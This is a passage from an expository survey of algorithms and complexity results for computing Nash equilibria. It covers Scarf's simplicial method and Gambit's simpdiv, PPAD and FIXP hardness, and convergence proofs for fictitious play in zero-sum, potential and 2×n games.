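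The earlier version for products required proper labellings, which restrict the labels on the boundary. General labellings remove this restriction and describe the complementarity condition on the boundary more naturally. The walk can then move through lower-dimensional cells on the boundary as well as in the interior. This helps when many actions have probability zero in equilibrium, since the walk can stay on a face where those probabilities are zero.

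Gambit, a free software package for game theory, includes this algorithm as a program called simpdiv. Gambit's *Equilibrium computation* explains that the program finds an approximate fixed point on one grid, starts from that point on a finer grid, and repeats this until the largest regret of any player is small enough. The command-line version starts by default with every player giving all actions equal probability, and it halves the grid step at each refinement. In rock-paper-scissors that starting point is already the equilibrium, so a user who wants to watch the method work must supply a different one.

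The stopping rule multiplies a tolerance by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, so rescaling the payoffs does not change the result. The default tolerance is 10⁻⁸ on the command line, but Gambit lists 10⁻⁷ for the Python function. Payoffs in rock-paper-scissors with w = 1/2 range from −1 to 1/2, so the command-line default accepts a regret of up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. An optional limit on the number of grid steps, called a leash, stops long walks but removes the guarantee of finding an equilibrium.

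The program returns at most one approximate equilibrium per starting point, with probabilities written as fractions. A different starting point may lead to a different equilibrium, and the Gambit notebook *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* warns that the result can be arbitrarily far from the starting point. According to Gambit's *Install* page, version 16.7.0 (July 2026) fixed a row-swapping mistake that had caused errors in simpdiv, so it is worth separately checking the regret of results from older versions.

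Finding a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game doesn't require searching the product of the players' strategy simplices. With five players and three actions, the mixtures that all players could share form a two-dimensional triangle, but simpdiv searches a ten-dimensional space, and the five strategies it returns may differ.

### Related path-following methods

The Lemke–Howson algorithm, which gave Scarf the idea of a path that cannot branch, works only for two-player games. In these games, each player's payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the algorithm can follow the straight edges of polytopes to an exact equilibrium without a grid. Some games have equilibria that it cannot reach from its standard starting point, even by chaining several paths. It can also search for an equilibrium in which both players use the same mixture. To do this, McLennan and Tourky convert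 a symmetric two-player game into an "imitation game", in which the second player only wants to match the first player's action. Its equilibria correspond one to one with the symmetric equilibria of the original game.

McLennan and Tourky also use imitation games to find fixed points of general functions. Their method keeps a list of earlier points and their images, and solves an imitation game to choose the next point as a weighted average of the images. It needs no subdivision, but the game can grow with every step. For the function f(x) = x/2, starting at 1, it comes within a millionth of the fixed point in about 20 steps. Scarf's method needs at least a million steps on a single fixed grid that fine, but a stack of halving grids would need only about 40 triangles.

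The global Newton method, which Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson published in 2003, handles any number of players. It first adds bonuses to the payoffs, large enough to make the equilibrium obvious, then follows the equilibrium as the bonuses change until they reach zero. Following this curve requires derivatives of the payoffs, while Scarf's method only computes a label at each grid point. The user must also supply a direction for the bonuses. Gambit derives this direction from a starting profile in which each player has a single most likely action, so the method can't use simpdiv's default start of equal probabilities.

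## What the fixed-point guarantee delivers and what it costs

Gambit's program refines its grid until the measured regret is small enough. We can also calculate in advance how fine a grid would guarantee this. Such a grid is modest in size for three actions but enormous for ten.

### How fine the grid must be

We assume a two-player symmetric game with payoffs between 0 and 1. The distance between two mixtures is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it is at most 2. The width D of a cell is the greatest distance between any two of its points.

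When the opponent's mixture moves from one point of the cell to another, at most D/2 of the probability shifts between actions, because the probability some actions gain equals the probability others lose. Payoffs differ by at most 1, so the payoff from a deviation changes by at most D/2. The average payoff can change by up to D because both players' mixtures move.

Now let x be any point of a fully labelled cell, and let v be the corner with label a. Action a earns no more than the average at v, so

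u_a(x) ≤ u_a(v) + D/2 ≤ ū(v) + D/2 ≤ ū(x) + 3D/2

The cell has a corner for every label, so the inequality holds for every action, and the regret anywhere in the cell is at most 1.5D, where D is the cell's width. With k players, the bound becomes (k − 1/2)D, because the mixed strategies of all k − 1 opponents can change at once. This argument relies on the narrower labelling rule.

The width of a cell depends on the number of actions as well as on d. In the standard subdivision, we get from one corner of a cell to the next by moving 1/d of probability from one action to its neighbour in a circular order, so any two corners differ by some of these moves. Moves between separate pairs of actions each add 2/d to the distance between the corners, while moves that share an action partly cancel. Three actions can form only one separate pair and ten can form five, so the width is 2/d with three actions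 and 10/d with ten.

To guarantee a regret of 0.01, we need the following grids:

| actions | steps d | cells | estimated walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 90,000 | 375 cells |
| 5 | 600 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 2,250 cells |
| 10 | 1,500 | 4 × 10²⁸ | 21,600 cells |

The last column uses Dohmen and Schoeber's estimate for a walk from the boundary, which assumes a direct route. Real walks can take long detours, like the one that visited 20 of 25 cells before reaching the dominant action. The number of cells is only an upper limit on the length of the walk, and we have no reason to expect a typical walk to come anywhere near 10²⁸.

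The regret bound is also only an upper limit, and the true regret can be much smaller. In rock-paper-scissors with w = 1/2, payoffs span a range of 1.5, so the bound on the grid of quarters is 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.125. That is more than the regret of any mixture in the game, while the true regret in the central cell is at most about 0.16. It makes sense to start with a coarse grid and measure the regret, as Gambit does, rather than choose d from the bound.

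### Low regret far from any equilibrium

Yannakakis uses "weak approximation" for a point that the map moves only slightly (the "almost" problem) and "strong approximation" for a point close to a true fixed point (the "near" problem). Scarf's method finds a weak approximation, which for the Nash map is an ε-equilibrium, after a small adjustment to ε.

The following game shows how the walk can end far from the only equilibrium. Let the deviation payoffs be

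u1 = 5x2 − 6x1

u2 = 6x1 − 5x2

u3 = −0.001

One of the first two actions always earns at least 0, so action 3 is never a best response. The only symmetric equilibrium is (5/11, 6/11, 0).

On a grid of tenths, 6x1 equals 5x2 only at the corner where everyone plays action 3. Everywhere else on the grid, action 1 or action 2 earns −0.1 or less, which is lower than −0.001, so label 3 appears only at that corner. The only fully labelled cell is the one next to the corner, so every walk must end there. The corner has a regret of 0.001 but is at distance 2 from the equilibrium, the largest possible distance between two mixtures.

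With a grid of twelfths, the point (5,6,1) gets label 3 as well. The walk from the corner of action 1 then stops in the first triangle it enters, which contains the equilibrium. But a user who doesn't know the equilibrium can't tell that twelfths are fine enough and tenths are not. If we replace 5 and 6 by 500 and 501 in the payoffs, every grid with fewer than 1,000 steps fails in the same way.

If we keep refining the grid, the regret of the answers goes to zero, but the answers may jump between different equilibria. Since the simplex is compact, some subsequence converges, and its limit has zero regret and is therefore an exact equilibrium. If the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, the whole sequence converges to it. The compactness argument gives no rate of convergence, and when there are several equilibria it gives no rule for choosing a convergent subsequence.

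In three-player games, an ε-equilibrium can be far from every exact equilibrium even when ε is extremely small. Yannakakis reports a family of such games, from his work with Kousha Etessami, whose descriptions grow in proportion to n while ε shrinks like 1/2^(2^(cn)) for some constant c. Each game has an ε-equilibrium at a distance of almost 1 from every exact equilibrium, where 1 is the maximum possible distance on the scale used. Writing out such an ε in full would take exponentially many digits.

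### When the function is a black box

Scarf's method uses only the function's values at grid points. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that any such method needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case to find even a weak approximation. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes the result for two dimensions, where the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of binary digits of accuracy.

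In one dimension, bisection needs only one more evaluation for each extra binary digit of accuracy. In a triangle, however, the label of a single point doesn't determine which part to keep. We would have to count the doors along a dividing line to know which side must contain a fully labelled cell, and the number of doors can grow with d.

Eaves's stack of halving grids is also a black-box method, so the lower bound applies to it. Its runs were short in Dohmen and Schoeber's tests because those used smooth functions, which are far from the worst case. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, cite later work that extended the exponential bound to randomized and quantum algorithms. For strong approximation, no finite number of evaluations is enough.

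These results leave open whether Nash equilibria are hard to compute because, as Yannakakis points out, black-box access is a severe restriction. A program that has the payoff table can do much more than evaluate the Nash map. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can solve u1 = u2 = u3. Complexity theorists therefore needed a different way to assess the problem's difficulty when the program has the payoffs.

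### PPAD and two-player games

NP-completeness, the usual evidence that a problem is hard, doesn't fit the problem of finding an equilibrium, because an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check. Goldberg explains the obstacle with an argument by Nimrod Megiddo. Suppose we could turn any logical formula into a game so that we could tell from any of its equilibria whether the formula can be true. Then for a formula that can never be true, an equilibrium would be a short, checkable proof of that. Most complexity theorists doubt that all such formulas have short proofs.

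In the early 1990s Papadimitriou proposed a class built around path-following instead. Its defining problem, End of the Line, takes two circuits as input. Given any n-bit string, one circuit computes the next string on a path and the other computes the previous one. The all-zeros string has a successor but no predecessor. The task is to find another string where some path begins or ends. One must exist, but there are 2ⁿ strings, so following the path from the start can take exponentially long.

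The class PPAD contains every problem that can be converted into End of the Line in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Finding a fully labelled cell belongs to PPAD because the walk is a path of the kind used in End of the Line, and we can give it a direction by always crossing doors with label 1 on the left and label 2 on the right. A PPAD problem is PPAD-complete if End of the Line can also be converted into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for one complete problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class.

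Chen and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. The proof builds a game whose equilibria encode the fixed points of a chosen function. In Goldberg's account, it starts from a version of matching pennies with n options, in which every action has an identical copy. In equilibrium, each player puts about 1/n of the probability on each pair of copies but can split it between the two in any way, so the split can store a number between 0 and 1. Small extra payoffs then make these numbers depend on each other, which lets the game perform a computation.

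The theorem also covers some approximate equilibria. With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, finding an equilibrium with regret at most n^(−c) is PPAD-complete for every constant c > 0. So no method can find ε-equilibria in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

For a fixed ε such as 0.01, an exhaustive search by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the search, which tries only mixed strategies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k, with k about 12 log n/ε² for n actions. For ten actions and ε = 0.01, k is about 276,000 and each player has more than 10⁴³ candidate strategies. This exceeds even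 the number of cells in Scarf's grid, so the search is mainly of theoretical interest. The best polynomial-time guarantee in the survey is a regret slightly above 1/3.

All of this concerns the hardest games. According to Li and colleagues, an algorithm can find an equilibrium of a two-player game in polynomial time with high probability if every payoff is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, shows how linear programming solves every two-player zero-sum game, including rock-paper-scissors with w = 1, in polynomial time.

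PPAD-completeness is also weaker evidence of hardness than NP-completeness. If P equals NP, PPAD problems are easy, but they could be easy even if P and NP differ. Goldberg considers this a fair criticism. His main reason for believing they are hard is that End of the Line allows arbitrary circuits, which seem very difficult to analyse by any fast method.

### Exact equilibria with three or more players

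If the payoffs in a two-player game are rational, the game has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. With three players, every equilibrium may be irrational, as in Nash's poker game. Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP for such problems. It contains problems of finding fixed points of functions that a circuit can compute using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. The Nash map is one of these functions, and finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete.

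Etessami and Yannakakis showed that PPAD is exactly the version of FIXP in which the circuit may multiply only by constants and may not divide. Such a circuit computes a piecewise linear function, which has a fixed point with rational coordinates.

Strong approximation problems form their own class, FIXPₐ. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) defines the class's basic problem as finding a point within a given distance δ of a fixed point. Scarf's algorithm places weak approximation of the Nash map in PPAD. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts the same division in an economic model of first-price auctions, where finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete and finding an exact one is FIXP-complete.

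How hard FIXP is remains unclear. Suppose we want to estimate the probability of one action in any exact equilibrium of a three-player game. Guessing 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2. Yannakakis reports that guaranteeing any smaller constant error is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. The sum can be extremely close to the threshold, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding this. Polynomial memory is enough to solve the approximation problem. No result rules out a fast algorithm for it, although Yannakakis considers one very doubtful.

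### The end of one particular path

The end of any path solves End of the Line, but Scarf's walk finds the end of the path it starts on. Predicting that end is much harder. Goldberg (2015), in *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete even for a triangle. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

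The proof encodes a logical formula on the grid. Two neighbouring lines of points, one of each colour, form a "wire" that the walk must follow. Each part of the formula becomes a box, and the wire leaves the box by one exit if that part is true and by another if it is false. The boxes are nested, and the exit from the outermost box gives the truth value of the whole formula. If we could predict the end of the walk quickly, we could evaluate any such formula quickly.

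The colours in this proof come from an arbitrary circuit and need not correspond to the payoffs of a three-action game. Finding some fully labelled cell, rather than that particular one, is still only a PPAD problem. An earlier result shows that finding the endpoints of the Lemke–Howson algorithm is also PSPACE-complete, in this case for actual two-player games. Goldberg calls the algorithm's efficiency in practice a "paradox".

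A result from September 2026 lies between these two problems. In a nondegenerate two-player game, every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. In the game that rewards two players for choosing the same action, the two equilibria in which neither player randomises have index +1, and the one in which both flip a coin has index −1. Lemke–Howson paths run from an endpoint of index −1 to one of index +1. The artificial starting point has index −1, so a path from it always ends at an equilibrium of index +1.

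Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, proved that finding any equilibrium of index +1 is complete for PPADS. This class accepts only the end of a path as a solution, whereas PPAD also accepts the beginning of another path, so PPADS is at least as hard as PPAD, though nobody knows whether it is strictly harder. Index +1 also matters outside path-following, because an isolated equilibrium must have it to be asymptotically stable under a broad class of dynamics.

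### Why symmetry alone does not help

Symmetric two-player games are no easier to solve than other two-player games, even though we only need to find one mixture, because we can turn any two-player game into a symmetric one. Goldberg gives a construction that is older than PPAD. We first add a constant to all payoffs to make them positive, which does not change the equilibria. Each player of the new game then chooses a role and an action for that role. The players receive the shifted payoffs if they choose different roles, and nothing if they choose the same one.

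For example, in one version of matching pennies, the row player earns 4 if the coins match and 2 if they differ, while the column player earns 1 if they match and 3 if they differ. The symmetric game has four actions. The table shows the payoff to the player who picks the row.

| | row heads | row tails | column heads | column tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row heads | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| row tails | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
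| column heads | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| column tails | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) is a symmetric equilibrium, since each action earns 1.2 against it. Dividing the first two probabilities by their sum, 0.6, gives (1/2, 1/2), the row player's equilibrium strategy in the original game. Dividing the last two by their sum, 0.4, gives (1/2, 1/2) for the column player.

This reduction to a symmetric game works in general. If everyone chose the row role, everyone would earn 0, and switching to the column role would give a higher payoff, so both roles have positive probability in equilibrium. Within each role, players use only actions that do best against the other role, which is the condition for an equilibrium of the original game. A fast method for symmetric games with twice as many actions would therefore solve all two-player games quickly.

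The conversion is less reliable for approximate equilibria. If the row role has probability α, a regret of ε in the symmetric game can become a regret of up to ε/(α(1 − α)) in the original. *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization* (2020) gives an example in which a good approximation turns into a poor one. But a different conversion, due to Gale, Kuhn and Tucker, preserves hardness. *On incremental deployability* (2018) uses it to prove that symmetric ε-equilibria, too, cannot be found in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

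*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) shows that, in games with only some symmetries, finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of them is still PPAD-complete in general, and CLS-complete when all players share one payoff. *Settling Some Open Problems on 2-Player Symmetric Nash Equilibria* (2014) proves that finding an equilibrium in which the two players of a symmetric game behave differently is NP-complete. Megiddo's argument does not apply to this problem because such an equilibrium need not exist.

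### Many players and few actions

Symmetry helps when there are many players and few actions. It keeps the payoff table small because a player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many opponents choose each action. With 100 players and three actions, 15,150 numbers describe the whole game, while a table without symmetry would need a row for each of 3¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, showed how to find a symmetric equilibrium of such a game to any desired precision. Their method tries every support, meaning every set of actions the equilibrium might use. For each support, it requires the actions in use to have equal payoffs and the others to earn no more. With n players, these conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities of degree at most n − 1, with one unknown per action in use, and a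 known procedure solves them. With m actions, the total time is polynomial in n^m and in the number of digits, so for fixed m it is polynomial in n.

In a two-player game the payoffs are linear, so checking each support takes only a linear program. A game with three actions has seven supports, and one with ten actions has 1,023. Checking all 1,023 gives an exact equilibrium, whereas the grid needed for Scarf's guarantee has 4 × 10²⁸ cells for the same game. With 50 actions there are about 10¹⁵ supports, so this approach becomes impractical too.

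The result depends on every player having the same payoff rule. In an anonymous game, payoffs still depend only on how many opponents choose each action, but each player may have a different payoff table. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) shows that finding an exact equilibrium of these games is FIXP-complete with n players and three actions. Even finding an approximate equilibrium with regret 1/n takes more than polynomial time, assuming End of the Line needs exponential time. Earlier work gives a polynomial-time method for a larger regret of n^(−a), for any fixed a between 0 and 1.

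## Fictitious play and the games where it converges

Fictitious play needs only a count of how often each action has occurred, so it avoids the grid in Scarf's method, which must be enormous to guarantee a small regret when there are many actions. George Brown described fictitious play in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and a 1951 paper as a way to compute the value of a zero-sum game. Each step takes little computation, but the method finds an equilibrium only in certain classes of games.

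### Brown's rule

Two players play the same game over and over. Each one counts the opponent's past actions, treats their frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it. The first actions are arbitrary. If x(t) and y(t) are the frequencies after t rounds, then

x(t+1) = x(t) + (b − x(t)) / (t + 1)

y(t+1) = y(t) + (c − y(t)) / (t + 1)

where b is a best response to y(t) and c is a best response to x(t), each written as a strategy that puts all its weight on one action. The frequencies always move straight towards the current best responses, in steps that get shorter.

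In a symmetric game, one count is enough. From any first action, the mixture follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + (b − x(t)) / (t + 1), where b is a best response to x(t)

Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, interpret this as a growing population in which a newcomer arrives at every step, adopts a best response to the current population, and keeps it permanently. The two-player rule reduces to the one-mixture rule when both players start with the same action and break ties in the same way. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, use this fact to describe both players with a single list of counts in symmetric zero-sum games.

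Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players update in turn, so the second player already knows the first player's latest action. Nearly all later work has them update simultaneously. The difference matters for one of the classes of games below.

### The frequencies converge, but play may not

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with w = 1, shows what convergence means here. Suppose the first action is rock and ties between best responses go to the lowest-numbered action. The rule then produces one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last.

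| rounds | rock, paper, scissors played | regret of the frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.222 |
| 36 | 8, 12, 16 | 0.111 |
| 81 | 21, 27, 33 | 0.074 |
| 900 | 280, 300, 320 | 0.022 |

The frequencies approach one third each, but the actions never settle. After 900 rounds the rule selects rock 61 times in a row, and an opponent who noticed could win nearly all of those rounds. Someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium can ignore this and use the frequencies.

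Two players with separate counts can do worse. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* credits Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps with showing that convergence of the frequencies means little in coordination games. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action, A or B, and nothing otherwise. In the first round, one plays A and the other plays B. Each then responds to what the other did, so they swap actions and mismatch again. Now both have frequencies of one half and are indifferent. If each always breaks ties by returning to their first action, they never match. The frequencies converge to the equilibrium in which both players flip a coin and earn 1/2 on average, but the players earn nothing.

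If the frequencies converge to a single point, that point is an equilibrium. An action that is not a best response to the limit is not a best response to frequencies close enough to it. After some round nobody plays that action again, so its frequency falls to zero. Only best responses to the limit keep a positive frequency, which is Nash's condition for an equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to games that we can solve by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions. Nobody plays such an action after the first round, so its frequency falls, and the frequencies of actions that were worth playing only against it then fall too. In the earlier three-action game where the third action always has a payoff of 2, players using fictitious play choose that action from the second round on, and their regret drops below 0.01 after 200 rounds.

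Fictitious play also works on the game in which Scarf's method, using a grid of tenths, stopped at the wrong corner. Starting from that corner, it moves away at once. After 12 rounds it has played the three strategies 5, 6 and 1 times, in proportions close to the true equilibrium (5/11, 6/11, 0).

### Zero-sum games

Brown conjectured that his method always converges in two-player zero-sum games, and Julia Robinson proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951). Her theorem covers every finite game of this kind, with any starting actions, any way of breaking ties, and either simultaneous or alternating updates. In her numerical examples, the alternating version seemed to converge faster.

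Let A(x, y) be the row player's expected payoff, which the column player pays. The row player wants it high and the column player wants it low. The players' total gain from deviating is

V = A(b, y) − A(x, c)

where b and c are again best responses to y and x. This is the sum of the two players' regrets, because the payoff A(x, y) that both currently expect cancels out. The value of the game always lies between A(x, c) and A(b, y), so the method provides its own error bounds. In the example above, after 36 rounds, the value must be between −1/9 and 1/9.

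Robinson's proof is an induction on the number of actions. She assumes the theorem holds for every game we get by deleting actions, and divides the rounds into long blocks of T rounds. She then tracks V multiplied by the number of rounds so far, which measures gains in total payoff.

If some action is never a best response during a block, the block is also a stretch of play in a smaller game. By the induction hypothesis, the total gain then grows by less than εT/2 over the block if T is large enough. If every action is a best response at some point in the block, the actions' total payoffs are all close together at its end, and the total gain is at most 4aT, where a is the largest payoff in absolute value. After t rounds, the total gain is therefore below 4aT + εt/2. Dividing by t shows that V is below ε once t reaches 8aT/ε.

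The induction also has to cover blocks in the middle of play. These do not start from zero counts, so Robinson proved the theorem for arbitrary starting totals.

Her theorem guarantees that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria, which may contain more than one point. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives games in which the frequencies never converge to a single equilibrium. In one such game, the row player has two actions and the column player has three. The row player receives 1 for matching either of the first two columns, 0 for failing to match them, and 1/4 whenever the column player chooses the third. In equilibrium, the column player chooses the third column, and the row player may use the first action with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4.

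While the row player's frequency is strictly inside this range, the column player keeps choosing the third column. That column gives both rows the same payoff, so whichever row was ahead stays ahead, and the row player repeats it until the frequency leaves the range. Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can stop the frequencies from wandering if they start outside the equilibrium set. The regret still goes to zero, so fictitious play can still be used to find an approximate equilibrium.

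### A shorter proof in continuous time

Robinson's argument is hard to visualise. If we let the players update continuously, a few lines of calculus are enough. The frequencies then follow

dx/dt = (b − x)/t and dy/dt = (c − y)/t

Measuring time as s = ln t removes the division by t. The equations become dx/ds = b − x and dy/ds = c − y, known as the best response dynamics. Wu, Mu and Yang (2024), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games*, note that the two systems trace the same paths and differ only in speed.

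While b and c stay the same, A(b, y) changes because y moves towards c, and A(x, c) changes because x moves towards b:

- A(b, y) changes at the rate A(b, c) − A(b, y)
- A(x, c) changes at the rate A(b, c) − A(x, c)

When we subtract, A(b, c) cancels and

dV/ds = −A(b, y) + A(x, c) = −V

The players' total gain from deviating, V, shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. V does not jump when a best response changes, because the old and new actions earn the same at that moment. So V falls like e^(−s), which is 1/t in the original time t. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, Brown had already sketched a proof with this quantity, and Josef Hofbauer and Christopher Harris worked it out in the 1990s.

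In discrete time, the calculation still holds between switches. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) proves that if both best responses are still best after a step of size η, the gain is multiplied by exactly 1 − η. With η = 1/(t + 1), the gain times the number of rounds stays constant. This product rises only when a player switches too late. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the best action's total payoff stays at 2 through the first run of scissors and nearly all of the next run of rock, then rises to 3 because the rule plays rock once more after paper has tied with it.

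These overshoots slow the method down but do not prevent convergence. Because the steps keep getting smaller, the points that the discrete process keeps returning to must lie on paths of the continuous process that extend indefinitely into both the past and the future. If V were positive anywhere on such a path, it would grow without limit going backwards along the path. But V is at most a fixed multiple of the payoff range, so it must be zero everywhere on the path.

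### Identical interests and potential games

Games in which all players receive the same payoff are the opposite extreme from zero-sum games. Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved that fictitious play converges in these games for any number of players. Their result also covers any game that has the same best responses as some common-payoff game to every combination of mixed strategies, because fictitious play depends only on best responses. They call all of these games with identical interests.

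The most useful members of this class are potential games. In an exact potential game, there is a single function P of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. In a weighted potential game, the two changes are proportional, with a fixed positive factor for each player. Either way, a player's payoff is a positive multiple of P plus a term that depends only on the others' actions, so the best responses are the same as if everyone received P. Congestion games, in which the payoff from using a road or a machine depends on how many people use it, are potential games.

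Every symmetric game with two players and two actions also has a potential function P. In the earlier game, players who match earn nothing, and players who choose differently earn 7 for action 1 and 3 for action 2. For this game, P is 4 if both choose action 1, 7 if they differ, and 0 if both choose action 2.

To see why fictitious play converges, let U be the common payoff, or P, expected at the current frequencies. In each round, every player's frequencies move a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way to a best response. The first-order effect on U is 1/(t + 1) times the sum of all players' regrets, which we can call R(t). The remaining terms arise because several players move at once, and each contains at least two factors of 1/(t + 1). So, for some constant K that depends on the game,

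U(t+1) − U(t) ≥ R(t)/(t + 1) − K/(t + 1)²

The common payoff therefore rises, apart from possible losses of order 1/t². These losses have a finite sum and U is bounded above, so the sum of the terms R(t)/(t + 1) must also be finite. Since the sum of 1/(t + 1) is infinite, R(t) cannot stay above any positive number forever.

R(t) also cannot keep rising back to a fixed positive level. It changes by at most a constant times 1/(t + 1) per round, so each climb from r to 2r takes long enough to add at least a fixed amount to that sum. Infinitely many climbs would make the sum infinite. So R(t) goes to zero, and the frequencies approach the set of equilibria.

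In the game with payoffs 7 and 3, if p is the frequency of action 2, the expected value of P is 4.9 − 10(p − 0.3)². If the first action is 1, p is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5 in the first five rounds, and the expected value of P is 4, 4.5, 4.89, 4.875 and 4.8. The small losses in the last two of these rounds occur because p overshoots the equilibrium at 0.3. Such losses are at most 10/(t + 1)², and p converges to 0.3.

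Ordinal potential games require only that P rises exactly when the switching player's payoff rises. This class is much larger, and the order of updating matters in it. Berger proved that Brown's alternating version converges in every nondegenerate two-player ordinal potential game, where nondegenerate means that no player has two actions with the same payoff against the same action of the opponent. The actions themselves settle at an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

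His proof relies on what Monderer and Sela call the improvement principle in *Fictitious Play and No-Cycling Conditions* (1997). Suppose a player switches from action i to action k just after the opponent has played j. Before j was counted, i was at least as good as k, and afterwards k is at least as good as i. So k must earn at least as much as i against j, and in a nondegenerate game it earns strictly more. If the players update in turn, every switch therefore raises P. There are only finitely many combinations of actions, so the switching must end.

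When players update simultaneously, both can switch actions at once. Each switch is then an improvement only against the action the opponent has just abandoned, as happened with the two players who kept missing each other. Berger conjectured that simultaneous play also converges in nearly all ordinal potential games, but did not prove it.

### Games where one player has two actions

Almost all two-by-two games reduce to one of the cases above, so they need no new method. Let x1 be the probability that the row player uses the first row, and y1 the probability that the column player uses the first column. The first row's advantage over the second is a linear function of y1, so unless it is constant we can write it as C(y1 − y*), where y* is the value of y1 at which the row player is indifferent. Similarly, we can write the first column's advantage for the column player as D(x1 − x*).

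Let f = (x1 − x*)(y1 − y*). If C and D are both positive, the players have the same best responses as if both received f as their payoff. If both are negative, they have the same best responses as if both received −f. If the signs differ, one player's best responses maximise f and the other's minimise it, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Fictitious play therefore converges in all three cases.

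If C is zero, the row player's preference between the rows does not depend on what the column player does. Either one row is always better, and the column player eventually learns to respond to it, or the two rows are always equally good, and convergence can depend on how ties are broken. Koichi Miyasawa, who first proved convergence for two-by-two games in 1961, assumed a particular tie-breaking rule. Monderer and Sela (1996) showed in *A 2×2 Game without the Fictitious Play Property* that the result is false without such a rule.

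We can construct a failure of this kind by hand. The row player always earns 0, and the column player earns 1 for matching the row player's choice of heads or tails. The row player is indifferent, so they can play heads until the frequency of heads reaches 2/3, then tails until it falls to 1/3, and so on. Each swing takes longer than the last. The column player responds correctly to these frequencies, but when the row player's frequency of heads reaches 2/3, only about 5/9 of the column player's own past plays are heads. The column player's regret returns to about 0.15 twice in every cycle. If ties always go to heads instead, the process converges.

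The result extends to all nondegenerate games in which one player has two actions and the other has any number n. Berger (2003) proved this in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, which appeared in a journal in 2005. Monderer and Sela had proved it for n = 3 and conjectured that it holds for larger n.

His proof reduces the problem to two dimensions by representing every state of the game as a point in a rectangle. The horizontal coordinate is the probability that the first player uses their first action, and the vertical coordinate is how much more that action earns than the other. The path moves right above the horizontal axis, where the first action is better, and left below it.

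Paths in the rectangle cannot cross, so a path that fails to converge must wind towards a closed loop with straight edges. Berger compares similar triangles to show that if such a loop has more than four edges, there is another with two fewer. Repeating the argument leads to a loop with four edges, which the triangles at its left end rule out.

This proof is for continuous time. Berger says the discrete case follows with some tedious calculation, which he omits. Wu and colleagues cite the theorem for both continuous and discrete time, and use a different projection to prove continuous-time convergence for some games in which each player has three actions. For each player, they find the mix of actions that would make the opponent indifferent among all three of the opponent's actions, allowing negative probabilities. Their result applies if both players' mixes include a negative probability.

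Fictitious play also converges in some games where higher actions by one player make higher actions more attractive to the other. Vijay Krishna proved this in 1992 for such games with diminishing returns, again assuming a tie-breaking rule. *Two More Classes of Games with the Fictitious Play Property* notes that it remained open whether nondegeneracy could replace that rule.

### Symmetric games with a stable interior equilibrium

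Hofbauer showed that fictitious play converges in symmetric two-player games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy. This is a mixture of all the actions that does better than any other strategy adopted by a small share of the population, and it is the game's only symmetric equilibrium. Many games that meet this condition have neither a potential nor opposed interests.

The proof tracks the regret itself. Let u(p, q) be the expected payoff for playing p against q, and let R = u(b, x) − u(x, x) be the regret of the current mixture x. If we differentiate as in the zero-sum case, we get

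dR/ds = −R + Q, where Q = u(b, b) − u(b, x) − u(x, b) + u(x, x)

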